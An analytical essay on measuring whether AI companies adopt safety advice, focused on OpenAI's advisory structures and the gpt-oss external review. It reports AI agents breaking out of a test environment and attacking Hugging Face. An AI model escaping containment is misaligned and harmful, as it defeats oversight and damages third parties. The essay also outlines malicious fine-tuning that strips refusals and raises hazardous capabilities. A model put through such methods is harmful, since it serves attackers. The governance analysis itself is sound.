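# Measuring how far AI developers' safety recommendations are adopted by management

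## How safety recommendations reach management in AI companies

Companies that build large AI models employ people to look for ways the models could cause serious harm, and they also take advice from committees and outside specialists. Most of these people cannot change a product or postpone a release themselves, so they put a proposal to someone who can. The proposal may then be adopted, rejected or changed along the way. Counting how many proposals are adopted is one way to judge whether a company acts on the advice it gets.

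A *recommendation* is a recorded proposal that management do, stop or change something for safety reasons. Concerns that nobody writes down are excluded because they cannot be counted. The *adviser* is the person or body, inside or outside the company, that makes the recommendation, and *management* means those with authority to accept or reject it.

### From finding to checked work

Suppose a tester finds that an unreleased model refuses to help with a dangerous laboratory procedure when a user asks outright, but helps when the user spreads the request over several conversations. This finding becomes a recommendation when the tester drafts a proposal that, before release, the company should build monitoring that links conversations from the same account.

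Colleagues then comment on the draft. One may drop the recommendation because it would cost too much or because another team is already looking into the problem. This is an example of *selection*, which is any process that decides which possible recommendations go forward and are therefore counted. Another colleague may reword the draft so that the company need only "explore" linked monitoring. This is an example of *dilution*, which is weakening a recommendation's content so that it is easier to accept or to call implemented.

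After the tester submits the draft, management decides whether to accept the recommendation. It is *accepted* when management has said it will do what the tester recommended, *implemented* when engineers have built the monitoring, and *verified* when someone other than those engineers has confirmed that it was built. The *acceptance rate* is the number of accepted recommendations divided by a stated total, such as all those submitted. The *implementation rate* is calculated the same way from implemented recommendations. The two rates can differ for a long time. If management accepts the proposal in March and releases the model in June before the monitoring is built, the recommendation still counts as a success in the acceptance rate.

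### Who advises and who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's policy for testing its models for capabilities that could lead to severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research. In each area, OpenAI defines a High threshold for capabilities that significantly increase existing risks and a Critical threshold for those that open a qualitatively new route to severe harm.

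The main adviser is the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of company leaders from different functions. Before a deployment, staff run automated evaluations and compile the results in a Capabilities Report for the SAG. If the SAG finds that the model has crossed a threshold, it recommends the corresponding safeguards. If it wants more evidence, it can recommend a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attempt by human experts to draw out the dangerous behaviour. A second document, the Safeguards Report, lists the ways harm could occur, the protections against each, how well they work and what risk remains. Based on this report, the SAG can recommend deployment, ask for further evaluation of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and recommend stronger ones or different release conditions.

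All of these recommendations go to OpenAI's "Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership makes the final decision, including whether to release the model and how much remaining risk to accept. It also appoints the SAG's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes final decisions within the group. Leadership can decide without the SAG's participation, so the group cannot, in OpenAI's word, "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board may reverse a decision or order a different course of action.

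The SAG's recommendations on deployment are advisory rather than binding, because Leadership can reject them and proceed. The board can bind Leadership, but the framework doesn't require it to step in when Leadership rejects a recommendation. The SAG does decide some earlier questions itself. It approves the threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to harm, and makes the final decision when staff are unsure whether the framework covers a model. These decisions affect any count of SAG recommendations, because a model outside the framework never goes through the reviews that produce them.

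The SAG may also ask for independent expert opinions, and any employee can raise a concern that the company is violating the policy. OpenAI has agreed to give four outside evaluators access to its internal systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

### Three kinds of recommendation

Safety recommendations vary greatly in how much they demand of the company. The least demanding usually concern tests or reports, such as running another evaluation, getting a second opinion or stating a limitation more plainly. A second kind would change the safeguards, for instance by training the model to resist known tricks, monitoring its use more closely or restricting who has access. A third kind, the *release-blocking recommendation*, would delay or stop the training or release of a model.

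Timing often decides which kind a proposal belongs to. The linked monitoring in the example is a safeguard change if engineers can finish it before the planned launch. If they need another three months and the adviser insists that the monitoring come first, the same proposal is release-blocking. A slow laboratory study can delay release in the same way. The framework's rules also make some advice release-blocking. A model with High capability must have sufficient safeguards before deployment, so if the SAG finds them insufficient, it is in effect advising against release until they are fixed. For a Critical model, the framework prescribes halting further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Anyone sorting recommendations should therefore look at the effect each one had on the schedule when the adviser submitted it, whatever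 its wording.

OpenAI also instructs the SAG to strive for recommendations that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still mitigating the risk. There is a good case for this, since a narrow fix is better than a broad one that removes the same danger but delays other work. But if the SAG makes few recommendations to block a release, it is hard to tell whether few were needed or the advisers were following this instruction.

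One of the SAG's options, recommending deployment, falls outside all three kinds because it proposes no change for the sake of safety. A management that wants to launch will nearly always accept it. Suppose the SAG recommends deployment ten times and stronger safeguards four times in a year, and Leadership accepts all ten deployment recommendations but only one of the four for safeguards. The acceptance rate is 79% (11 of 14) for all recommendations, but 25% for those that propose a safety change.

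In July 2026, OpenAI's own AI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the response. The company paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on the latest models intended for deployment and put its largest planned run of that type on hold. It also extended its monitoring, which required computing power estimated at roughly 20% of that used to run the monitored models. These are demanding measures of the second and third kinds, but OpenAI presents them as its own decisions and does not trace them to recommendations by the SAG, so they cannot be counted in an acceptance rate.

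### Whether the 2025 framework still governs

On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) announced a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI wrote in the announcement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The new framework does not change the division of power. For details of deployment governance, it refers readers to the appendix of the Preparedness Framework that sets out the roles of the SAG, Leadership and the board.

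The newer document adds some duties around the decision, but none of them gives advisers a veto. OpenAI commits to recording why it considers a model's risks acceptable, drawing on recommendations from the SAG and outside experts "as available and appropriate". The board of OpenAI Ireland Limited also exercises oversight for European purposes.

In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that extends beyond the current text. The company was still using the framework on 1 September, when *Path to Astra* designated its Astra model as the first to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In 2025, OpenAI had expected to update the framework again before any model reached that level. Four weeks after the designation, *Towards safety cases for frontier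 AI training* reported that OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify safety cases (structured, evidence-based arguments about a system's risk) for its training runs.

No replacement for the 2025 text appears to have come out by mid-November 2026, so its appendix is still the best available statement of who decides, although practice has since changed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated 18 November, describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. The company adds that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the board's committee. That is looser than the 2025 wording, under which the SAG reviews the reports for every deployment in scope. The new post also covers training and internal use, so "may" perhaps reflects only the wider range of decisions. If it means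 that fewer cases reach the SAG, the group will make fewer recommendations, and its acceptance rate could change even if Leadership treats advice as it did before.

### The dispute over the Preparedness team

The SAG judges reports that other people write, so a dispute about those people is relevant here. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team had assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), which relays the newspaper's account, senior staff in existing teams took over the work subject by subject, and nobody appeared to have lost their job.

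OpenAI denies the Financial Times report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web, which had published Constantin's article. The outlet had not asked OpenAI for comment before publishing and later acknowledged that it should have. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) reports that the company gave the same statement to a second outlet. OpenAI added that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when Constantin updated the article on 18 August.

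In both accounts, senior people are responsible for separate subjects, but the accounts differ on whether a Preparedness team still exists around them. Constantin's original article concluded that no single team now has an overview of all the subjects. If that is right, it is not obvious who would write the recommendation on a danger that spans two subjects, such as a model using cyber skills to interfere with its own training. In OpenAI's account, the subjects come together under the head of safety. In May, OpenAI listed a Head of Preparedness, separate from the Head of Safety Systems, among those who could propose amendments to the Frontier Governance Framework, while the August statement mentions only a head of safety. This is weak evidence of a change, because a two-sentence press statement may not mention every role. The SAG is a separate body from the Preparedness team, and OpenAI still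 referred to it in November.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's division of roles cannot be assumed to represent the industry's. Anthropic and Google DeepMind, two of its main competitors, have their own safety frameworks. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The August 2025 version lists accountability as a common element, meaning that companies intend to set up internal and external oversight of whether they carry out their policies. It also lists commitments to halt development if a dangerous capability arrives before the protections against it. METR cautions that each policy is unique.

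AI companies that all commit to oversight may give their oversight bodies different levels of authority. One body may be able to stop a release, another may have a right to be consulted, and a third may only receive a report afterwards. Comparing acceptance rates from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI therefore requires checking each company's current framework for who appoints the advisers, whether management can decide without hearing them, and who can overturn the decision. An acceptance rate of 90% is little evidence that management is willing to take safety advice if it is obliged to comply.

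### What companies disclose about the path

If OpenAI follows its policy, it has the internal records needed to count the safety recommendations that management accepts and rejects. The company commits to documenting the relevant reports made to the SAG, along with the group's decision and reasoning. Employees may request a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, within limits for highly sensitive information. For major deployments, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, its evaluations in each area, its reasoning for the decision to deploy and any other decisive context, but it does not commit to publishing a count of recommendations made, accepted and rejected. This describes only OpenAI's commitments and does not show whether any AI company publishes an acceptance rate for internal recommendations. OpenAI has released a count for recommendations from outside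 reviewers of gpt-oss, its openly downloadable models.

The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and several executives may propose amendments to OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI commits to publishing material updates and its justifications for them in a changelog within 30 days. Outsiders could count the changes listed there, but the changelog would not include proposals that OpenAI rejected, so they could not use it to calculate the share of proposals adopted.

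OpenAI's disclosures about Astra leave a similar gap between the finding and the decision. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that the model might have Critical cyber capabilities. It then required monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools. Previously, it had required monitoring only for reinforcement learning and evaluations. OpenAI disclosed the finding and the new requirement within two weeks, but not who had proposed the requirement, whether an earlier draft was stricter, or whether Leadership had rejected other proposals made with it.

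## How an adoption rate is calculated, with a published case

OpenAI reported adopting 11 of 22 recommendations for gpt-oss. To judge such a figure, readers need to know what the company counted as adopted, which recommendations it included in the total, and when it stopped counting.

The acceptance and implementation rates divide the number of accepted or implemented recommendations by a stated total, so both count a corrected footnote as much as a new monitoring system. A weighted rate allows for the difference. It gives each recommendation a weight *w* for its importance and an outcome *x* between 0 (nothing done) and 1 (everything done), then divides the sum of weight times outcome by the sum of the weights:

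weighted rate = Σ(*w* × *x*) ÷ Σ*w*

Suppose an adviser recommends a monitoring system (weight 5) and two corrections to a report (weight 1 each). The company makes the corrections and doesn't build the system. Its implementation rate is 67% (2 of 3), but its weighted rate is 29% (2 ÷ 7).

A promise to implement a recommendation counts only towards the acceptance rate. According to Quartz's *OpenAI's new safety committee has some suggestions*, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee finished a 90-day review in 2024 and made recommendations in "five key areas", and the company said it would implement them. The acceptance rate was 100% on the day of the announcement, but outsiders could not work out the implementation rate from it.

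Whoever calculates the rate must also decide what counts as one recommendation. The committee's security area covered both extra staff for round-the-clock operations and work on an industry centre for sharing threat information. If OpenAI did only the first, they could record one success, half a success, or one success and one failure.

### What goes in the total

Suppose advisers submit 40 recommendations in a year. By the end of December, management has answered 30 of them and accepted 24. The deadlines for 16 of the accepted recommendations have passed, and staff have finished 12 of those 16 and none of the others. All of the following rates are correct:

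| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, out of all submitted | 24 ÷ 40 | 60% |
| Accepted, out of those answered | 24 ÷ 30 | 80% |
| Implemented, out of all submitted | 12 ÷ 40 | 30% |
| Implemented, out of those accepted | 12 ÷ 24 | 50% |
| Implemented, out of those due | 12 ÷ 16 | 75% |

Counting only answered recommendations makes sense if the other ten arrived in the last week of December. But if they arrived in February, management has had ten months to reply, and leaving them out lets it raise its adoption rate by not answering the recommendations it finds awkward.

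Counting only the recommendations that are due has a similar problem. It fairly excludes a two-year project that is on schedule after six months, but management often sets the deadlines. In this example, management could postpone the four overdue deadlines to the next year and report an implementation rate of 100% (12 of 12) without any further work.

### Credit for partial adoption

Many recommendations are only partly carried out. Suppose engineers build the linked monitoring from the earlier example, but only for paying customers. A strict rater would give this no credit, a generous one would give full credit, and a third might give half.

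Giving a partly adopted recommendation half credit assumes that half the work brings half the benefit. If an attacker can open a free account in two minutes, monitoring only paid accounts removes very little of the danger. In another case, the first tenth of the work might remove most of it. If evaluators don't know which case applies, it is better to report the number of partly adopted recommendations separately and show how the adoption rate changes with the credit given.

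Weights have the same weakness, because they can stand for the severity of the harm, the urgency of the work or its cost to the company, and these can rank the same recommendations differently. An urgent correction, for example, may take only ten minutes. Weights are also easier to trust if someone chose them before management replied, since anyone choosing them afterwards can see which ones produce a good result.

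### One year's recommendations or everything still open

An adoption rate can track one year's recommendations until they succeed or fail, or it can measure the share of all open recommendations that staff completed. The two methods can produce very different results for the same company.

Suppose advisers submit 20 recommendations every January, and staff implement 14 of them by December and never get to the other six. If the rate is calculated separately for each year's recommendations after 12 months, it is 70% every time. If it is calculated across all recommendations open that year, the first year's rate is also 70%, but the second year starts with six leftovers and 20 new recommendations, so implementing 14 gives 54%. By the fifth year, there are 44 on the list and the rate has fallen to 32%, even though management is no less willing to take advice. Management could also bring the rate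 back to 70% by declaring the 24 oldest recommendations out of date.

Tracking the recommendations made in a single year is better for finding out how management treats new advice, provided that each year's group is compared at the same age. The 2024 group will usually show a higher adoption rate than the 2025 group if it has had an extra year. The list of all open recommendations is more useful for finding out what remains undone, which may include a danger that advisers identified four years ago.

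### What the outside reviewers examined at OpenAI

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Anyone can download the models' weights, the numerical values that make them up, and train the models further, which is called fine-tuning. OpenAI can't withdraw a downloaded copy or add a safeguard to it that the new owner can't remove.

The company therefore tried to make the larger model as dangerous as a skilled attacker could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this "malicious fine-tuning". The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, until it almost never refused. To raise its biological capabilities, they trained it to search the web and gave it specialist data. For cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking competitions. The imagined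 attacker has technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but can't build a comparable model from scratch. The tests were meant to show whether such an attacker could bring gpt-oss to the High threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI asked outsiders to critique this method rather than repeat the experiments. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that few organisations outside the major AI labs have the infrastructure and expertise the experiments required. The reviewers were METR; SecureBio, a non-profit that works on risks from biotechnology; and Daniel Kang, a researcher who has studied hacking by AI agents. They received an early draft of the paper, details of the training data and results from trying the method on an older model, o4-mini. They also had a one-hour question session with the researchers,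 according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which accompanied the release.

METR describes the scope as "intentionally narrow". A recommendation had to concern additional evaluations or better elicitation (drawing out the most dangerous performance a model is capable of) and be relevant to catastrophic risk. OpenAI also had to be able to carry it out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. These rules kept slow and expensive proposals out of the total. METR did not consider whether OpenAI should release the model.

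The recommendations went to OpenAI's researchers and to the Safety Advisory Group, but neither METR nor OpenAI has published who decided on each one. The count therefore shows what the company did with the advice, but not whether its Leadership was involved. It is closer to an implementation rate than an acceptance rate, because OpenAI reports the recommendations it "acted on" and gives no separate figure for those it agreed to.

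### The published figures

OpenAI reports acting on 11 of the 22 recommendations from all the reviewers, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers had marked as high-urgency. These figures imply that it acted on 2 of the other 10, though OpenAI doesn't state this. The adoption rate is therefore 50% overall, 75% for high-urgency recommendations, and 20% for the others.

METR made 17 recommendations and published a table of the results. The lower-urgency column below shows METR's totals minus its high-urgency figures.

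| Type of recommendation | High-urgency | Lower-urgency | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | 4 of 4 | 1 of 3 | 5 of 7 |
| Additional evaluations | 1 of 1 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
| Mitigations | none made | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Other information | 0 of 1 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 3 |
| Total implemented | 5 of 6 | 3 of 11 | 8 of 17 |

According to METR, OpenAI indicated in the model card that it had incorporated 9 of the 17 recommendations. The card's account of the review gives only combined figures for all the reviewers, so the figure of 9 comes from METR's report.

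The counts of 8 and 9 probably differ in whether they include one high-urgency recommendation, which asked for clear criteria for judging a model to have High capability. METR classes it as partially addressed and leaves it out of its 8, while OpenAI lists clarification of these criteria among the changes it implemented. The adoption rate is 47% (8 of 17) if this recommendation gets no credit, 50% if it gets half credit and 53% (9 of 17) if it gets full credit. Neither organisation confirms this explanation, but it would account for the difference without any disagreement about the other 16 recommendations.

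METR was fairly generous with another recommendation, which asked for graphs showing how performance in both biology and cybersecurity improves when the model gets more computing time per question. METR counts this as implemented, while noting that OpenAI provided the graphs for one evaluation. OpenAI says it added graphs for both subjects, and Wallace and colleagues include some for hacking challenges, so full credit seems reasonable. Someone relying only on METR's description might have given half credit.

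The total is also debatable. METR made its one suggestion for a mitigation (a measure to reduce the risk itself) under an earlier version of OpenAI's guidelines, which allowed such proposals. The later version covered only elicitation and evaluations. Removing that recommendation gives an adoption rate of 50% (8 of 16). Also removing the three requests for other information, which don't fit neatly under elicitation or evaluations, gives 54% (7 of 13).

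Weighting recommendations by urgency has a larger effect. If each high-urgency recommendation counts three times as much as a lower-urgency one, the adoption rate from METR's figures is (3 × 5 + 3) ÷ (3 × 6 + 11), or 62%. A weight of ten gives 75%. Whatever the weights, the result stays between 27%, the rate for lower-urgency recommendations, and 83%, the rate for high-urgency ones. Publishing those two rates is therefore more informative than publishing any single weighted figure, and readers can apply whatever weights they prefer.

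### Checking the figures against each other

OpenAI reports 11 adopted recommendations, but the appendix to its model card appears to list only ten under "Recommendations Implemented". The web version has the same ten. One entry may cover two recommendations. A likely candidate is the entry that combines clearer capability criteria with a decision about a particular biology test. If the list is complete and each entry is a single recommendation, the rate is 45% (10 of 22).

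The count of 12 high-urgency recommendations is harder to explain. METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations and labelled six of its own high-urgency. SecureBio and Kang together made the other five, and even if all five were high-urgency, the total would be 11.

OpenAI's and METR's figures would be consistent if OpenAI counted as high-urgency one adopted recommendation that METR placed in the lower group. METR's 17 would then consist of seven adopted high-urgency recommendations, two adopted lower-urgency ones and eight that OpenAI declined. The other reviewers' five would all be high-urgency, with two adopted and three declined. These add up to OpenAI's totals of 22 recommendations, 11 of them adopted, and 12 high-urgency recommendations, 9 of them adopted. The label could have changed because METR and another reviewer made the same suggestion and OpenAI merged the two under the more urgent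 label. This is only a reconstruction, and more extensive merging could produce the same totals.

OpenAI may have been unable to adopt every recommendation, because two of those in the appendix seem to conflict. Both concern ProtocolQA, a test in which the model reads about a failed laboratory procedure and has to work out how to fix it. OpenAI lists keeping ProtocolQA as a required part of the assessment among the recommendations it implemented, and removing ProtocolQA from the thresholds among those it declined. If reviewers recommended both, OpenAI could adopt at most 21 of the 22. It is not certain that they did, because METR says it asked OpenAI to justify including the test, which is slightly different from asking OpenAI to keep it.

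OpenAI kept ProtocolQA because, despite its limitations, the test provided a safety signal that nothing else did. METR had particular reason to care about the test because an earlier model, o3, had scored above the expert level on all four biology evaluations except ProtocolQA. A weak or unreliable result on it could therefore affect whether OpenAI classed a model as High. When advisers disagree like this, making a decision involves declining one of their recommendations.

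Scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools or choose among several attempts, also appears in both lists. For its cybersecurity evaluations, OpenAI tried a scaffolding method in which the model proposes several next steps and selects the best, and it counts that as implemented. It declined to apply a similar method to all evaluations because it expected little further gain. The count could include these as two recommendations with different outcomes, or as one broad recommendation that OpenAI partly carried out.

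OpenAI has published reasons for only some of its refusals. It adopted 11 of 22 recommendations, so it should have declined 11, but the appendix gives reasons for declining only three high-urgency ones. The model card doesn't describe the other eight. In its November 2025 post, OpenAI wrote that it had provided rationales for the recommendations it did not adopt. METR confirms that it received rationales for its own recommendations, so the statement may well be accurate, but outsiders can't read most of the reasons.

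### Who controls the evidence behind the count

Comparing the draft that the reviewers saw with the final paper would be the easiest way to settle these questions, but OpenAI treats such drafts as confidential. METR originally mentioned differences between the two versions when describing how OpenAI responded on the capability criteria, and later removed this at OpenAI's request. METR's nondisclosure agreement required OpenAI's approval before publication, though METR reports that the approval process did not change its conclusions.

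This arrangement was normal for OpenAI. Excerpts from its contracts show that outside assessors must get written approval before they publish. OpenAI also told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that surveyed AI companies about safety, that it has the final say over the content of its system cards, although it shares planned summaries with the evaluator first. So OpenAI controlled its own count and could require changes to METR's. METR still published a lower figure and an unresolved criticism, which is some evidence that OpenAI did not use its approval to remove unfavourable findings.

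The terms for outside evaluators have changed somewhat since then. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the conditions published by Apollo Research, one of the four outside evaluators that OpenAI agreed to embed in November 2026. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not request removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. With a similar right in 2025, METR could at least have told readers how much the missing comparison mattered.

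Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to OpenAI employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Access to employees and internal messages would help an assessor learn why OpenAI had declined a recommendation.

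A reviewer can also show uptake without calculating a rate. METR (2026) published two versions of its review of an Anthropic report on the risks of automated AI research. The second version takes account of changes METR expected Anthropic to make, and an appendix describes how the two differ. Readers can see which criticisms METR dropped in the second version and which it kept, without relying on either organisation to decide what counts as implemented.

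### What OpenAI changed

The ten listed changes fall roughly into five new tests or analyses, two changes to training and three edits to the text, though some combine several kinds of work.

The most substantial testing change was a new evaluation, TroubleshootingBench, which OpenAI added after a request to check the ProtocolQA results more thoroughly. It was based on 52 laboratory procedures that specialists had used themselves and that were not available online, so a model was unlikely to have seen the answers during training. All the models scored below 36.4%, the level that separated the top fifth of the 12 human experts from the rest. OpenAI also updated a virology evaluation, separated wrong answers from refusals, tried the new scaffolding in cybersecurity and plotted the effect of giving the model more attempts. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts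 at each professional hacking challenge to solve 75% of them.

In training, OpenAI checked that its settings would produce the strongest performance and added data resembling ProtocolQA. To make the data, it used o3 to insert mistakes into existing laboratory procedures, then trained gpt-oss to find them. The model still fell short of human experts at correcting such procedures. METR counts this work as one of its high-urgency recommendations, while Wallace and colleagues say they built the dataset because early experiments had shown that the model trailed experts most in this area. Both accounts can be true, but OpenAI might have done the work without METR's advice, and a count of implemented recommendations would be the same either way.

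In the text edits, OpenAI states its assumptions about attackers with few resources, explains the capability criteria and describes how it calculated human experts' scores. The edit about attackers is unfinished by OpenAI's own account, because the company marked estimates of future fine-tuning costs for follow-up. For the edit on capability criteria, OpenAI also reran o3 on ProtocolQA with certain websites blocked.

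All ten changes concern how OpenAI tested the model or described the tests. The training changes affected only the attack versions, which OpenAI did not release. None of the changes altered the downloadable model, added a safeguard to it or set a condition for its release. They belong to the least demanding kind of recommendation described earlier, though some took a lot of work. Building TroubleshootingBench, for example, meant recruiting experts to write procedures and others to attempt the questions.

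### How little 17 recommendations can support

With 17 recommendations, each one counts for almost six percentage points, so a single disagreement, such as the one over the capability criteria, is enough to move the rate from just below half to just above it.

If someone wants to use the 17 to estimate how OpenAI treats such advice in general, there is also uncertainty from chance. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this for a proportion. If *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of recommendations and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval, the two ends of the range are:

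(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 9 of 17, the Wilson interval runs from about 31% to 74%. If researchers calculated intervals this way for many samples, about 95% of them would contain the true rate. The simpler textbook formula adds and subtracts the same margin on each side of the observed rate, and it is unreliable for very small samples. For METR's 5 of 6, it gives an upper limit of 113%, whereas the Wilson interval runs from about 44% to 97%.

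With a range of 31% to 74%, the company could be adopting less than a third of the recommendations it receives or nearly three-quarters of them. Using the full set of 22 narrows the range only slightly, to about 31% to 69%. Narrowing it to about 45% to 60% would take ten times as many recommendations as were used for the first range, with 90 of 170 adopted.

The evidence that OpenAI favoured urgent recommendations is a little stronger but fragile. If urgency made no difference and OpenAI picked 8 of METR's 17 recommendations at random, the chance of picking at least five of the six high-urgency ones would be about 4%. If OpenAI had adopted four high-urgency recommendations instead of five, and one more lower-urgency one, the corresponding chance would be about 25%. If METR had given full credit for the partly addressed recommendation, it would be below 1%. Because the result depends so much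 on how one person classifies one recommendation, it needs support from other reviews.

A good objection to using these intervals at all is that the 17 are all the recommendations METR made, not a sample from a larger group, so 9 of 17 has no sampling error as a record of this review. Someone who only wants to know what happened in the summer of 2025 can ignore the interval and focus on whether the classifications are right.

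Treating the recommendations as a sample makes sense for estimating OpenAI's general tendency, such as how many recommendations it would adopt from another METR review under the same rules. Even then, the calculation assumes that the outcomes were independent, which they probably weren't. Several recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, so a decision to remove that test would have changed the outcome of all of them. If this dependence left only about half as much information as 17 independent decisions would provide, the range would widen to roughly 24% to 80%.

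A confidence interval doesn't account for the uncertainty in applying this adoption rate to other kinds of recommendations. The reviewers were limited to work that OpenAI could finish in 14 business days. A larger sample of such work would give a more precise estimate for small changes to tests, but it wouldn't show how the company responds to a request to postpone a release by three months.

### Whether the reviewers agreed with the result

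OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High capability in biology or cybersecurity, even after malicious fine-tuning. The adoption count doesn't show whether the reviewers agreed with this conclusion. A reviewer could think the model too dangerous even if OpenAI adopted every suggestion, or agree with the conclusion even if OpenAI declined most of them.

METR was not asked for a verdict on the release and did not attempt an overall assessment of the model's capabilities. SecureBio came closer to such an assessment because it also tested the model separately, finding that the fine-tuned version generally performed better than DeepSeek R1-0528, a leading open-weight competitor, but less reliably than o3. This supports part of OpenAI's argument, since OpenAI had judged o3 to be below the High threshold, but it is a test result, so the count of recommendations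 does not include it.

OpenAI later wrote that the reviewers had highlighted "decision-relevant gaps which were addressed" through their recommendations. METR agrees that OpenAI at least partly addressed all six of its high-urgency points. But METR still had concerns about the recommendation it classed as partial, which was about what a model would have to do to count as High.

OpenAI first answered that it decides through a "holistic process" involving test results, possible routes to harm and available safeguards. When METR raised the matter again after reading the published paper, OpenAI said that it has "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical capability, meaning criteria set before it sees the results. It did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or the procedure for registering them. The model card gives expert scores for individual tests and describes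 one of them as an indicative threshold, but it doesn't explain which scores, or how many, a model would have to exceed.

METR suggests that companies could show their current thresholds to the public or to outside reviewers before each evaluation that uses them. Without that, readers can check how gpt-oss scored on each test but not the conclusion that those scores fall below the High threshold. This recommendation counts for one-seventeenth of the unweighted rate.

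## Choosing recommendations that are likely to be accepted

The 22 recommendations for gpt-oss did not include any that OpenAI's 14-day rule excluded or any that the reviewers considered but did not submit. Every acceptance rate leaves out proposals like these. If advisers hold back proposals that management would refuse, the rate rises even though management is no more willing to take advice.

### How withholding raises the rate

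Advisers usually have some idea how management will respond to a recommendation, based on its past answers, the planned release date or what colleagues say. If they expect a refusal, they may only mention the idea in conversation and not formally recommend it. The idea is then left out of the adoption rate, which a refusal would have lowered.

Suppose advisers could make 40 recommendations in a year. Thirty are easy, such as rerunning a test, and each has a 90% chance of acceptance. The other ten are hard, such as postponing a release, and each has a 20% chance. The table shows how many acceptances the advisers can expect on average.

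| Submitted | Easy ones accepted | Hard ones accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 27 | 2 | 72.5% (29 of 40) |
| 30 easy, 2 hard | 27 | 0.4 | 85.6% (27.4 of 32) |
| 30 easy | 27 | 0 | 90% (27 of 30) |

Withholding eight hard recommendations raises the acceptance rate by 13 percentage points, but management accepts 1.6 fewer recommendations, which is 80% of the hard ones it would have accepted. If each hard recommendation does as much for safety as ten easy ones, the total benefit falls by about a third, from the equivalent of 47 accepted easy recommendations to 31.

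An outsider who sees only the 85.6% acceptance rate could wrongly conclude that management had become more willing to accept recommendations. If all 40 recommendations were submitted, management would have to accept about seven of the ten hard ones, instead of two, to reach that rate.

The same thing happens with other numbers. If advisers expect *A* acceptances from *N* submissions, leaving out a recommendation with a chance *p* of acceptance changes the expected rate from *A*/*N* to (*A* − *p*)/(*N* − 1), which is higher whenever *p* is below *A*/*N*. An adviser who cared only about the rate would drop every recommendation with a below-average chance. That would raise the average, so some of the remaining recommendations might then fall below it, and the adviser could keep dropping them until only those most likely to be accepted were left.

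Advisers can also be wrong about what management will refuse, and withholding recommendations makes it harder for them to find out. Suppose management would accept half of the hard recommendations. If the advisers submitted all ten, they would probably notice their mistake. If they submitted only two, management would refuse both about a quarter of the time, which would seem to confirm that it won't accept hard recommendations.

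### Why advisers hold recommendations back

One cause is a target for the acceptance rate. With a target of 85%, the advisers in the example can expect to fall short if they submit everything and to succeed if they withhold eight hard recommendations. Even when acting in good faith, a team judged on its acceptance rate has a reason to spend its time on proposals that will succeed, and it may sincerely describe this as practical.

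Public audit would be a good place to look for this effect, since some audit offices set targets for how many of their recommendations government carries out. A high rate could mean that auditors choose easier recommendations, but they may also have become better at writing workable ones or at chasing slow departments. A fall in the number of recommendations asking for major changes after an office introduced a target would be stronger evidence of easier choices, provided the problems it audited stayed much the same. If that number held steady and the rate still rose, the target would seem to have encouraged better follow-up instead. Without such a comparison, the idea that targets make auditors less ambitious is only a reasonable suspicion.

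Advisers may fear for their position as well as fearing a refusal. An unwelcome recommendation might lead to a poor appraisal, exclusion from later meetings or dismissal. An adviser who expects this may withhold a release-blocking recommendation even if it has a fair chance of acceptance. This fear doesn't always raise the adoption rate, since advisers may also withhold recommendations that management would have accepted.

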